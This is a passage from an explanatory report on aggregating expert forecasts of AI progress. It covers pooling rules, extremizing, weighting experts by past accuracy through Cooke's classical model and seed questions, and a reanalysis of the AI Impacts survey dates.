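The first term on the right is the experts' average score, and the second measures how much they disagree. If a system solves the benchmark, the three researchers' scores average 0.537, and their mean forecast of 30% scores 0.490. If none does, their scores average 0.137, and the mean forecast scores 0.090. In both cases the mean forecast's score is better than the researchers' average score by 0.047. If all three had forecast 30%, the two scores would have been the same.

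The logarithmic pool has the same relationship with the logarithmic score. If a system solves the benchmark, the researchers' average score is −1.474 and the pool's is −1.357. If none does, the scores are −0.415 and −0.298, so the pool scores 0.117 higher in both cases. Neyman and Roughgarden showed that many other proper scoring rules have a matching pool. The matching pool beats the experts' average score by the same amount whatever happens, and any other forecast would have a smaller gain for at least one outcome.

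This gives the analyst a way to choose between the two pools. The logarithmic score treats 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts, while the Brier score treats them as nearly the same. An analyst estimating the risk of a catastrophe probably cares about the difference and should use the logarithmic pool. If she would make the same decision at 1% as at 0.1%, the linear pool is fine. But the result compares her only with the average expert. It doesn't show that she has made the best use of everything the experts know.

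Disagreement also doesn't guarantee that the pooled forecast is close to the truth, because the experts may share a large error. Suppose each expert estimates how many points a system will score on a test, and each is typically wrong by s points. If the errors average out to zero and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, the mean of n estimates is typically wrong by

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

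With s = 20 and unrelated errors, the average of five experts' forecasts is typically wrong by 9 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is typically wrong by 15.5 points, and the average of a thousand forecasts is still wrong by 14. A survey of several thousand AI researchers can therefore measure their average opinion very precisely without being much more accurate than a small panel.

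### Identical forecasts, different answers

On a yes/no question, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds always stay between the lowest and highest forecasts. Sometimes the right answer lies outside that range.

Suppose two researchers start at 50%, and each sees evidence that favours the event by three to one. Each multiplies her odds of 1 by 3 and reports 75%. If they saw independent pieces of evidence, someone who knew both would multiply the odds by 3 twice and get 9, or 90%. But if they both read the same leaked test result, there is only one piece of evidence and the right answer is 75%.

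The analyst receives 75% and 75% in both cases. Any formula that uses only the forecasts must give the same answer both times, so it must be wrong in at least one case. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 75%, while squaring the odds gives 90%. Each answer is right in one case and 15 points off in the other.

There are also cases in between. Suppose each researcher has two clues, each favouring the event by √3 to one, and they share one of them. Together they have three clues, and the odds are (√3)³ = 5.2:

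| Evidence in common | Right answer | Right exponent |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 75% | 1 |
| One clue of two | 84% | 1.5 |
| None | 90% | 2 |

The exponent is thus a guess about how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Taking a plain average amounts to guessing that they all have the same evidence. The possible error grows with the number of experts. If ten experts each say 75%, the right answer could be anything from 75% to 99.998%.

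This is why the linear pool tends to be underconfident even when every expert is well calibrated. When the two researchers have independent evidence and both say 75%, the event happens 90% of the time. Their average is too close to 50%, although neither has made a mistake. McAndrew and colleagues cite a general proof that averaging calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. (The exception is when the experts always agree.)

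The analyst also needs to know where the experts started. If the three researchers who said 10%, 20% and 60% all began at 50% and saw independent evidence, she should multiply their odds together, which gives odds of 1/24, or 4%. If they all began at 10% instead, because systems rarely solve a benchmark of this kind within a year, then the researcher who says 10% has seen no evidence either way, and the other two have seen independent evidence in favour. Their odds are 2.25 and 13.5 times the starting odds of 1/9, so the pooled odds should be 1/9 × 2.25 × 13.5 = 3.4, or 77%. In this second case, extremizing away from 50% would move the pool in the wrong direction.

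An analyst can learn about overlap by collecting the experts' reasons, by comparing how they respond to imaginary cases, or by asking each expert what she thinks the others will say. All of these methods require more than the forecasts.

### How well extremizing has worked

An analyst with many past questions whose answers are known can look for the exponent that would have given the best scores, without relying on theory. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) did this in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, using the first year of a large tournament in which nearly 2,000 people forecast international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

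They were surprised that extremizing helped, and suggested two explanations. The first is random error near the ends of the scale. If the best available forecast is 99%, someone who errs upwards can go only one point too high, but someone who errs downwards can go much further, so errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards 50%. The second is that sensible forecasters make less extreme forecasts because they know they are missing information. Someone whose own evidence points to 90% may say 70% in case the facts she hasn't seen point the other way. That is reasonable for her, but the group as a whole has many of those facts. Such caution pulls both the mean and the median towards 50%.

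To compare the two effects, Baron and colleagues took 80 questions with two possible outcomes and split the forecasters on each question by how expert they considered themselves. They then found the best exponent for each group:

| | Best exponent | Brier score without extremizing | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| Self-rated experts, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
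| Others, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The median needed less extremizing than the mean, as the first explanation predicts, and the experts needed less than the others, who presumably felt they were missing more information. The less expert group's mean was the worst of the four before extremizing, but it produced the best score of all afterward. An analyst who compared only plain averages would therefore have misjudged which group was more useful.

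Baron and colleagues chose each exponent using the same questions they scored it on, which makes the results look better than they should. But dropping any single question changed the exponents little, so a few unusual questions don't explain the improvement.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. Their formula takes the geometric mean of the odds and raises it to a power. According to a summary in the online post *Aggregating forecasts*, it did better than several widely used methods, including the mean, the median and the ordinary logarithmic pool. The post adds that the real forecasts didn't fit the formula's statistical assumptions, so its success is more a practical result than a confirmation of the theory.

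Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, compared different orders for adjusting and averaging forecasts. The best of their simpler methods adjusted each person's forecasts first, then averaged them as log odds. It improved the Brier score by 26.7% over a plain average and did better on 86% of the problems.

These gains are large, but it is hard to know whether they would carry over to AI. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the concern that the exponent gives the analyst an extra number to adjust until the results on past questions look good. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best exponent was below one, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* models forecasters whose information partly overlaps and finds that the best amount of extremizing depends on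 the overlap, so it changes from group to group.

AI researchers read many of the same papers and see the same benchmark charts. Forecasters on a public platform can also see each other's numbers, so each forecast already reflects some of what the others know. Both kinds of overlap are reasons to use an exponent closer to one than those in the table. Extremizing would be better justified for researchers at rival companies who have different unpublished results. An exponent fitted to forecasts of elections and wars doesn't account for either the overlap or the unpublished results.

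### Guarding against the worst case

An analyst with no record to learn from can choose a formula that limits how far wrong she can be. In the example with two forecasts of 75%, she could report 82.5%, halfway between 75% and 90%, the right answers in the two cases. Her expected Brier score would be 0.0056 worse than the best possible in either case. If she reported 75% when 90% was right, or the reverse, it would be 0.0225 worse, four times as much.

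Robust aggregation applies this idea to much larger sets of possibilities. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, imagine an opponent who chooses what evidence the experts have to make the analyst's formula perform as badly as possible. If the opponent can choose anything, no formula can guarantee an improvement on the starting probability. Suppose two experts each see a different one of two fair coin tosses, and the question is whether the tosses match. Each expert says 50%, although together they know the answer.

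Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that evidence has diminishing returns, roughly meaning that each extra piece is worth less the more the analyst already has. This rules out the coins. They compare each method with somebody who knows all the experts' evidence and how it fits together, and measure how much of that person's improvement over the starting probability the method is guaranteed to achieve:

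| Number of experts | Trust one at random | Average them | Average and extremize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

No method that uses only the forecasts can guarantee more than 71% with two experts, or more than 36% with five. Averaging is therefore close to the best an analyst can do with the forecasts alone, if she is worried about the worst case. To do better, she needs to know the starting probability so that she can extremize away from it.

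Their version of extremizing multiplies the distance between the average and the starting probability by a fixed factor, which approaches √3, or about 1.73, for large groups. Suppose a large group averages 30%. If the starting probability was 50%, the new forecast is 50 − 1.73 × 20 = 15%. If it was 10%, the new forecast is 10 + 1.73 × 20 = 45%. (Neyman and Roughgarden designed the method for quantities of any kind, so with probabilities it can go above 100% or below zero, and the analyst has to cap it.)

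The percentages in the table are minimums, and real experts are unlikely to have the worst possible combination of evidence. But the proofs assume that every expert has drawn the right conclusion from her evidence, and AI researchers whose forecast dates move by decades when a question is reworded don't meet that standard. The starting probability is also disputed for long-range AI forecasts. People can look up how often systems have solved benchmarks within a year, but there is no such record for machines that do every human task.

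### Pooling the experts instead of their forecasts

An analyst can get around overlap if she knows how each expert responds to different situations. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) treats each expert as a function that turns observations into a forecast, then combines these functions into a new expert.

Their main example is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose new systems are small, medium or large, all equally common, and two well-calibrated experts forecast whether each system will pass a certain test. The first can't tell small systems from medium ones, so she gives both a 30% chance, and she gives large ones 70%. The second can't tell medium systems from large ones, so she gives both 60%, and she gives small ones 10%.

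The second expert's forecast shows that small systems pass 10% of the time. The first expert's 30% is an average over small and medium systems, so medium systems must pass 50% of the time. The second expert's 60% is an average over medium and large systems, so large ones must pass 70% of the time:

| System | First expert | Second expert | Mean | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
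| Medium | 30% | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| Large | 70% | 60% | 65% | 70% |

The analyst can work this out without seeing any test results. She needs to know how common each kind of system is, what each expert says about each kind, and that both experts are calibrated. Neither expert has to explain her reasoning, so the method could in principle work with purely tacit judgements.

Larger problems don't always have such a simple solution. Tang and Zhang found an efficient way to build a better expert if it can choose randomly between different forecasts for identical cases. If it must always give the same forecast for the same case, the problem is NP-hard, even with only two experts, one of whom always forecasts the overall average. This means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of situations grows. A hospital that has to explain its forecasts to patients may not want them chosen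 at random.

Tang and Zhang have in mind a setting such as a hospital with years of records showing what several doctors said about each patient. An analyst of AI progress has nothing comparable. She could describe 30 imaginary cases to each researcher, as in policy capturing, and learn roughly how each one responds. But she couldn't check that their answers were calibrated, and the method fails if they aren't. The method may suit AI forecasters better, because an analyst can run the same program on thousands of past questions and compare its forecasts with what happened.

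### Pooling the AI Impacts answers

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much these choices affect a published date. Adamczewski reanalysed it and tried several alternatives at each step.

Pooling the forecasts required a full curve for each respondent, giving their probability for every year. Each person had provided only three points on that curve, in one of two formats, and the question about occupations covered different periods from the one about tasks, so the raw answers couldn't be averaged together.

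AI Impacts used gamma curves, which have two adjustable numbers, so each curve can pass through two of the points but usually misses the third. AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest squared error, a measure that treats a miss of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%. When the curve couldn't fit all three points, it therefore tended to fit two of them well and an extreme one badly. One person's 90% became 99.98% this way, which multiplied her odds by 777. Adamczewski thinks more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He replaced them with curves that pass through all three points, and the pooled result barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

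AI Impacts averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, which is the linear pool. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. When respondents said how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the mean was 784,000 years and the median was 70.

Adamczewski considered the geometric mean of odds but couldn't use it. For almost any year, many of the fitted curves are so close to 0 or 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 0 or 1. A single 0 or 1 sets the pooled forecast to that value, and if both occur the formula is undefined. Better software wouldn't solve this, since many respondents entered 0% or 100% themselves.

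One remedy is to cap the extremes, for example by counting anything below 1% as 1%, but the choice of cap largely determines the answer. If three people say 0%, 20% and 60%, the geometric mean of odds is 26% when the lowest allowed forecast is 10%, 13% when it is 1%, and 7% when it is 0.1%. In the survey, the linear pool gave roughly the same results as a geometric mean of odds with every forecast capped at about 10% and 90%. Adamczewski considers that cap far too strict, because survey respondents were asked when the chance would reach 10% and 90%.

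He settled on the median, though with very low confidence that it is better than the mean. One attraction of the median is that the analyst gets the same year by pooling either the probabilities or the dates. The median probability reaches 50% in the year by which half of the respondents give at least a 50% chance, which is also the median of their 50% dates.

The median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it. For early years, a few people give high probabilities that raise the mean but leave the median low. For later years, when most people are nearly certain, a few doubters hold the mean down. The median therefore makes the group look more confident about the timing. The median can also be unstable when opinion is split, as it was about occupations, where many respondents were near 0% for 2080 and 2100 and many others were near 100%. If 51 people out of 100 say 5% and the rest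 say 95%, the median is 5%. If two people then switch from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean moves only from 49% to 51%.

His final step was to put the answers about tasks and occupations into the same pool, with equal weight for each question:

| Year when the pooled chance reaches | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
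| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table has 2110 for occupations, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The 80% date in the last row is earlier than either of the dates above it, so the row isn't simply a compromise between the other two, although its 50% date looks like one. Combining the questions can't produce that earlier date on its own. It comes mostly from the switch to the median, which reduces the influence of people who think machines may never do every job. Someone who quotes 2103 as the compromise date is also giving those people less influence.

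Extremizing would make the group look more confident in a similar way. Raising the odds to a power leaves 50% unchanged, so the 50% date for tasks would stay at 2047 whatever the exponent. With squared odds, the 20% date would move later, to when the original curve reached 33%, and the 80% date would move earlier, to when it reached 67%. But this assumes that a person with no evidence would give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by any given year, and nobody should think it is as likely to arrive by 2030 as by 2100.

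Adamczewski recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead of a single year, and reporting how much the respondents disagreed. His pooled probability for 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of the respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

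## Does weighting experts by past accuracy help?

Giving more weight to experts who have been more accurate in the past seems to improve pooled forecasts, probably in large part by taking weight away from badly overconfident people. But it takes many results to tell good forecasters from lucky ones, and results about AI progress tend to come in clumps that all point the same way.

### Cooke's classical model

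The most tested method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. Analysts have used it for nuclear accidents, volcanoes, melting ice sheets and other subjects where people need numbers that nobody can measure yet. Along with the questions they care about, analysts ask experts seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know but the experts don't. In an example from *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

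For each question, an expert gives three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one (her median), and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. Her values divide the possible answers into four ranges, to which she has given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) explains how the analyst turns such answers into pool weights.

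The analyst begins by counting how many of the true answers fell in each range. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that did, p₁ to p₄ are the expert's probabilities and N is the number of seed questions, the mismatch is

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

A range with no answers in it adds nothing to D. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst looks up this probability in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means her probabilities are almost certainly wrong.

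An expert could get a decent accuracy score with very wide intervals, so the analyst also measures how concentrated her answers are. For one question, her information score is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄),

where r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the plausible values that lie in each of her ranges. The plausible values usually run from the lowest to the highest that any expert gave (or the truth, if it lies outside), plus 10% at each end. The analyst averages this score over the questions.

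Each expert's weight is proportional to her accuracy score times her information score, but experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled forecast the best combined score on the seed questions. The final forecast is a linear pool with these weights.

### Two experts and ten seed questions

Suppose each seed question asks how many of a benchmark's 100 problems some unreleased system solved. On one of them, Ana's three values are 20, 40 and 60, and Bea's are 60, 65 and 70. The plausible values then run from 15 to 75. If their other answers are about as wide as these, the analyst might get the following:

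| | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below her lowest value | 0 | 3 |
| Between her lowest value and her median | 5 | 2 |
| Between her median and her highest value | 4 | 2 |
| Above her highest value | 1 | 3 |
| Mismatch D | 1.5 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information | 0.16 | 1.36 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.112 | 0.0025 |
| Pool weight | 98% | 2% |

About one answer in ten should fall outside Bea's intervals, but six did. Her narrow intervals make her information score eight times Ana's, but that is far too little to offset an accuracy score nearly 380 times lower. Any cut-off between their accuracy scores would exclude her.

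The weights greatly affect the result. If Ana and Bea gave these same values on a question the analyst cared about, the pool's median would be 60 with equal weights and about 40 with these weights.

The weights are also very sensitive to a few answers. If two of Bea's six misses, one above and one below, had fallen just inside her intervals, her accuracy score would have been 0.10 and her weight would have risen from 2% to 55%, more than Ana's, even though four of the ten answers would still have been outside her intervals.

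### Do the weights work on new questions?

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the classical model on 33 studies commissioned since 2006. The weighted pool had a better combined score than the equal-weight pool in all but one. But both pools were scored on the same seed questions used to set the weights, which favoured the weighted pool.

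In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how well the method performs on questions not used to set the weights. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue that Clemen raised. Clemen took 14 earlier studies, left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and checked the pool's forecast for the missing question. The weighted pool outperformed the equal-weight pool in nine of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, the weighted pool would do so in at least nine studies 21% of the time.

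Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to the weighted pool. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both experts fit the results equally well, so they get equal weight and the pool gives heads a 50% chance. Leaving out one tail puts heads ahead five to four. The expert who said 80% then gets four times the other's weight, and the pool gives heads a 68% chance even though the missing toss is a tail. Leaving out a head has the opposite effect, so the pool favours the wrong outcome for all ten tosses.

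This is a good objection to Clemen's test, which in the example gives the weighted pool an average Brier score of 0.46, against 0.25 for equal weights. But weighting two equally bad experts by their luck would make the pool worse even in a fair test on fresh tosses. After nine tosses one side must be ahead, so the pool gives at least 68% to one side of what looks like a fair coin, and its expected Brier score on a new toss is at least 0.28.

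Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of a study's seed questions, scored the pools on the other 20%, and averaged over every way of splitting them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later did the same with a larger collection:

| | Colson and Cooke | Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 33 | 49 |
| Experts | 320 | 530 |
| Seed questions | 369 | 580 |
| Studies in which the weighted pool did better | 26 | 42 |
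| Chance of that many if there were no difference | 0.1% | 0.00002% |

The 49 studies include the earlier 33, so the two sets aren't independent tests. Still, 42 wins out of 49 are hard to explain by luck.

However, the weighted pools won on a score that multiplies accuracy by information, and they won because their forecasts were more informative. Their average accuracy score on the held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the equal-weight pools. (A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5.) An analyst who wants a sharper forecast and can accept slightly worse calibration should use the weights, while one who mainly wants to avoid being surprised might prefer equal weights.

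Cooke and colleagues also compared single best guesses. The average of the experts' medians had errors typically 1.65 times as large as the median of the weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as the median of the equal-weight pool. They describe the first ratio as a 65% reduction in error, but it is a 39% reduction. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for their uncertainty and combining their whole distributions, which doesn't require a track record. In the salmonella example, the average of the medians was 533, while the median of either pool was close to the true value of 200. The comparison seems to have used the same questions that set the weights, which would favour the weighted pool.

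### Are the experts really different?

Weighting experts by past accuracy would be pointless if they differed in accuracy only by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning each panel's answers among imaginary experts, question by question, 1,000 times for each study. This shuffling spreads any skill evenly across the panel, so the real panels should resemble the shuffled ones if the differences were only luck. In that case, the real experts' average accuracy score should have exceeded the shuffled panels' 95th percentile in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

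In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. In the larger collection, about three-quarters of the 530 experts scored below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis.

Equal weights can do as well as performance weights even when experts differ, because the analyst has to estimate who is better and can get it wrong. Cooke and colleagues conclude that equal weights can't be as good if experts differ, but this doesn't follow. Economists have long found that a simple average of forecasts often does as well as weights fitted to past errors, even when some forecasters are better than others. They call this the forecast combination puzzle and usually attribute it to error in the weights. As a rough guide, fitting weights for m forecasters to T past outcomes increases the expected squared error by a fraction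 (m − 1)/T. With five forecasters and 20 outcomes that is 20%, which can easily cancel the benefit of weighting.

One of the ice-sheet studies shows how unstable the weights can be. It had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and the analysts recalculated the weights with each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 (excluded from the pool) to 1 (the only expert counted), depending on which three questions the analysts left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the weighting method in general but not the particular weights in any one study.

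### Do the seed questions measure the right skill?

Clemen also asked whether the model gives experts a reason to be honest on every question. Cooke proved that honesty gives an expert the best score in the long run, but with only ten questions she might do better by cheating. If all ten true values fall inside her intervals, split evenly around her medians, her accuracy score is 0.55. If she instead gives absurdly low values on one question, so that the true value is sure to be above them, her score can rise to 0.68, the same as Ana's, but an analyst would probably notice the absurd answer.

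Another way to weight experts is to score each answer separately, for example with the Brier score, and add up the scores. Colson and Cooke object that someone who says 50% for every coin toss would get the same total whether the coin landed heads 50 times out of 100 or every time. That is true, but a forecaster who noticed that the coin always landed heads would get a much better total than someone who kept saying 50%.

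It is harder to show that seed questions are relevant to the questions the analyst cares about. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs (1988) found that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict their performance on questions from their own field, so seed questions have to come from that field. Even then, the tests above show only that accuracy on some seed questions predicts accuracy on others. The analyst's own questions rarely get an answer, so experts' accuracy on them can rarely be checked.

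Bolger and Rowe (2014), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether weighting experts helps. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that they had not used the extensive public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, answered that only experimental evidence can settle the matter. A suitable experiment might give several panels both ordinary seed questions and harder, longer-range questions, then wait for the longer-range questions to resolve. Until someone does this on a large scale, Cooke has good evidence that experts differ in performance, but Bolger and Rowe can reasonably doubt that differences on seed questions carry over to harder, longer-range ones.

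### Other ways to use a track record

The Good Judgment Project had far more results to work with. It won the geopolitical forecasting tournament that Baron and colleagues drew on, which a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015 with thousands of forecasters and hundreds of questions. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports that the project's method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then extremized the result. Suppose three people forecast 60%, 70% and 80%, and the third gets 60% of the weight because of her better record, while the others get 20% each. The weighted mean is 74%, compared with a plain mean of 70%. Extremizing the weighted mean by squaring the odds then gives 89%.

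In this example, extremizing moves the forecast by 15 points, while weighting moves it by only four. In the tournament, a prediction market was more accurate than the plain average of people's forecasts. Teams' forecasts beat the market after the researchers weighted them by recency and past accuracy and extremized them. Because the researchers applied these steps together, the result doesn't show how much the accuracy weights contributed.

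Selecting superforecasters is a more drastic kind of weighting. Colson and Cooke point out that it gives no weight to 98% of the participants.

A good individual record is not quite what a pool needs, however. Suppose a system will solve 50 of a benchmark's 100 problems, and three experts predict 60, 60 and 35. The one who says 35 is the least accurate, but without her the average would be 60 instead of about 52. Budescu and Chen (2015), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, therefore measure how much worse the crowd's score would have been without each person:

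contribution = average over her questions of (crowd's score with her − crowd's score without her),

with higher scores being better. They drop everyone whose contribution is negative and weight the rest in proportion to it. In a test with 1,233 people and almost 200 current events, this did better than equal weights and better than weights based on individual accuracy. A person's contribution depends on who else is in the crowd, though, so an analyst would have to recalculate it for a new panel.

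Multiplicative-weights algorithms update the weights after every result. They come from computer science, where Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) developed an early version for combining yes/no predictions. In a version for the Brier score, everyone starts with a weight of 1, and after each question the analyst multiplies each person's weight by e^(−B/2), where B is her Brier score on that question. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened has her weight multiplied by 0.96, and someone who gave it 30% has hers multiplied by 0.78. The forecast is the weighted mean. However the questions turn out,

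pool's total Brier score ≤ best expert's total Brier score + 2 ln n,

where n is the number of experts. In other words, the pool can't end up much worse than the expert who turns out to be best, even though nobody knew at the start who that would be. The proof doesn't assume that the questions are independent or that past accuracy predicts future accuracy.

With five experts, the extra penalty is at most 2 ln 5 = 3.2 in total. That hardly matters over 1,000 questions, where it is 0.003 per question, but over ten questions it is 0.32 per question. A limit that high is useless, since anyone can get a Brier score of 0.25 by always saying 50%. The algorithm also adjusts slowly. If one expert's Brier scores over ten questions add up to 1 and another's add up to 2, the better one gets only 1.6 times as much weight. For small samples, this seems more sensible than the classical model's response,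 which could change Bea's weight from 2% to 55% because of two answers.

An analyst who worries that weighting will do worse than a plain average can enter the average as a sixth expert. The pool's total Brier score will then be at most 2 ln 6 ≈ 3.6 worse than the plain average's.

### Guessing who is skilled

Without accuracy scores, an analyst can look for other signs of skill, such as fame. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cite them, which is one measure of fame, has done about as well as weighting them equally.

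Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, tried many other signs. In one part of their study, 25 people, mostly postgraduates and early-career researchers, estimated the chance that each of 25 findings in social and behavioural science would hold up when somebody repeated the experiment. Other researchers had already repeated all of them, so the answers were available for scoring. Hanea and colleagues gave more weight to people who

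- gave narrower intervals around their estimates;
- changed their estimates more after discussion;
- wrote longer comments or gave more distinct reasons;
- scored better on a quiz about statistics and replication;
- said that they understood the claim.

Hanea and colleagues compared 21 pooling methods, some of which they could also apply to two sets of geopolitical forecasts. Most did only slightly better than a plain average, and they don't think the differences show that collecting the extra information is worth the effort. Giving more weight to people who gave more reasons produced one of the worse Brier scores. This is some evidence against giving the most weight to the experts who can explain themselves best, although Hanea and colleagues warn that workshop participants may have discussed reasons they never wrote down.

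The most consistently good method was to extremize the average without considering individual skill. However, Hanea and colleagues, like Baron and colleagues, already knew the outcomes when they chose how much to extremize.

### How many questions are enough?

Hanea and colleagues note that the evidence for performance weights comes from questions about quantities, and that yes/no questions require many more seeds. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose every event in a series has a 70% chance. One forecaster always says 70%, and another always says 80%. When an event happens, the worse forecaster gets a better Brier score, 0.04 compared with 0.09. When it doesn't, she gets 0.64 compared with 0.49. On average she is worse by only 0.01, so chance can easily hide the difference:

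| Independent questions | Chance that the better forecaster has the better total score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 62% |
| 30 | 72% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

The more people there are, the more likely it is that some will look skilled by luck. If 20 people guess at random on ten yes/no questions, there is a 68% chance that at least one gets eight or more right.

Ten questions about quantities can be enough to identify grossly overconfident experts, though not to rank the others. A well-calibrated expert would have six or more of the ten answers fall outside her 90% intervals only about once in 7,000 tries. Many experts are grossly overconfident, so identifying them may explain why the classical model works with so few seed questions.

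The table also assumes that the questions are independent. If the differences between the two forecasters' scores have a correlation of ρ from one question to another, n questions are worth only about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions are worth about nine. With a correlation of 0.3, no number of questions is worth more than about three.

### Seed questions for AI progress

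Seed questions about AI are easy to write. An analyst could ask what time horizon METR will report for a company's next model, how many problems the best system will have solved on a certain benchmark by December, or what it will cost in a year to run a model as good as today's best. She should ask for three values instead of a yes or no, because she then learns more from each answer.

Cooke and colleagues suggest that the analyst start with the question that matters, imagine an experiment that would answer it, and then look for a similar experiment that has been done but not published. To find out when machines will be able to do every task, for instance, she might imagine giving an AI system a random sample of the work that people are paid for. Some company has probably tried a version of this on its own staff's work, and its unpublished results would make good seed questions for experts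 who don't work there.

But these questions are seldom independent, because AI abilities tend to rise together. If one unexpectedly good model puts ten results above an expert's highest values, her accuracy score falls below one in a trillion. Yet she may have made only one mistake, or none if she had given such a model a 5% chance. The analyst can reduce this problem by spreading the questions over several years and including other subjects, such as electricity supply, company revenues and how many firms use AI.

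An analyst who weights experts by past accuracy has to be careful about which results she counts. If a survey asks when AI will reach each of 30 milestones and she scores only the milestones AI has reached, she will favour whoever expected fast progress, because the milestones that would count against them are still open. Questions with fixed deadlines avoid this, as long as she also scores the ones whose answer turned out to be no. Even then, people who always expect fast progress may have good records without knowing when it will slow down.

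Forecasting HLMI probably takes somewhat different skills from short-run forecasting. Someone can predict the next benchmark score by extending a trend for six months, but dating HLMI requires judging which trends will change over the next 20 years. An analyst could check how much the skills overlap by asking the same people questions that resolve in three months, one year and five years, and seeing whether accuracy on the short questions predicts accuracy on the long ones. Weighting may also make little difference if, for example, the accurate and inaccurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament had similar long-run beliefs, because weights based on short-run accuracy would then give nearly the same long-run forecast as equal weights.

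Until an analyst has such data, she could use seed questions only to exclude experts whose intervals are far too narrow, and weight the rest equally. In the example with ten questions, that would exclude Bea. If two of her misses had fallen inside her intervals, she would have been included with half the weight, which is still a big change but smaller than under the classical model.

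## Can the better informed be found before the outcome is known?

Experts' past accuracy may be a poor guide to who is right on a question like the arrival of HLMI. An analyst can also look for signs of knowledge in the answers people give today. One is the meta-prediction, or what each expert expects the others to answer. Someone who expects most of her colleagues to disagree, and gives her answer anyway, may know something they don't. Another is how much money people are willing to bet. Neither requires anyone to give reasons, so both can in principle use tacit judgement.

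### The surprisingly popular answer

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, probably because they know it is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people for their answer, how confident they were, and what percentage of others would say yes. Giving more weight to confident people didn't help, because both sides were about equally confident. But the people who said yes thought nearly everyone would agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, "no" got more votes than people had predicted on average. Prelec and colleagues propose choosing whichever answer is more popular than predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

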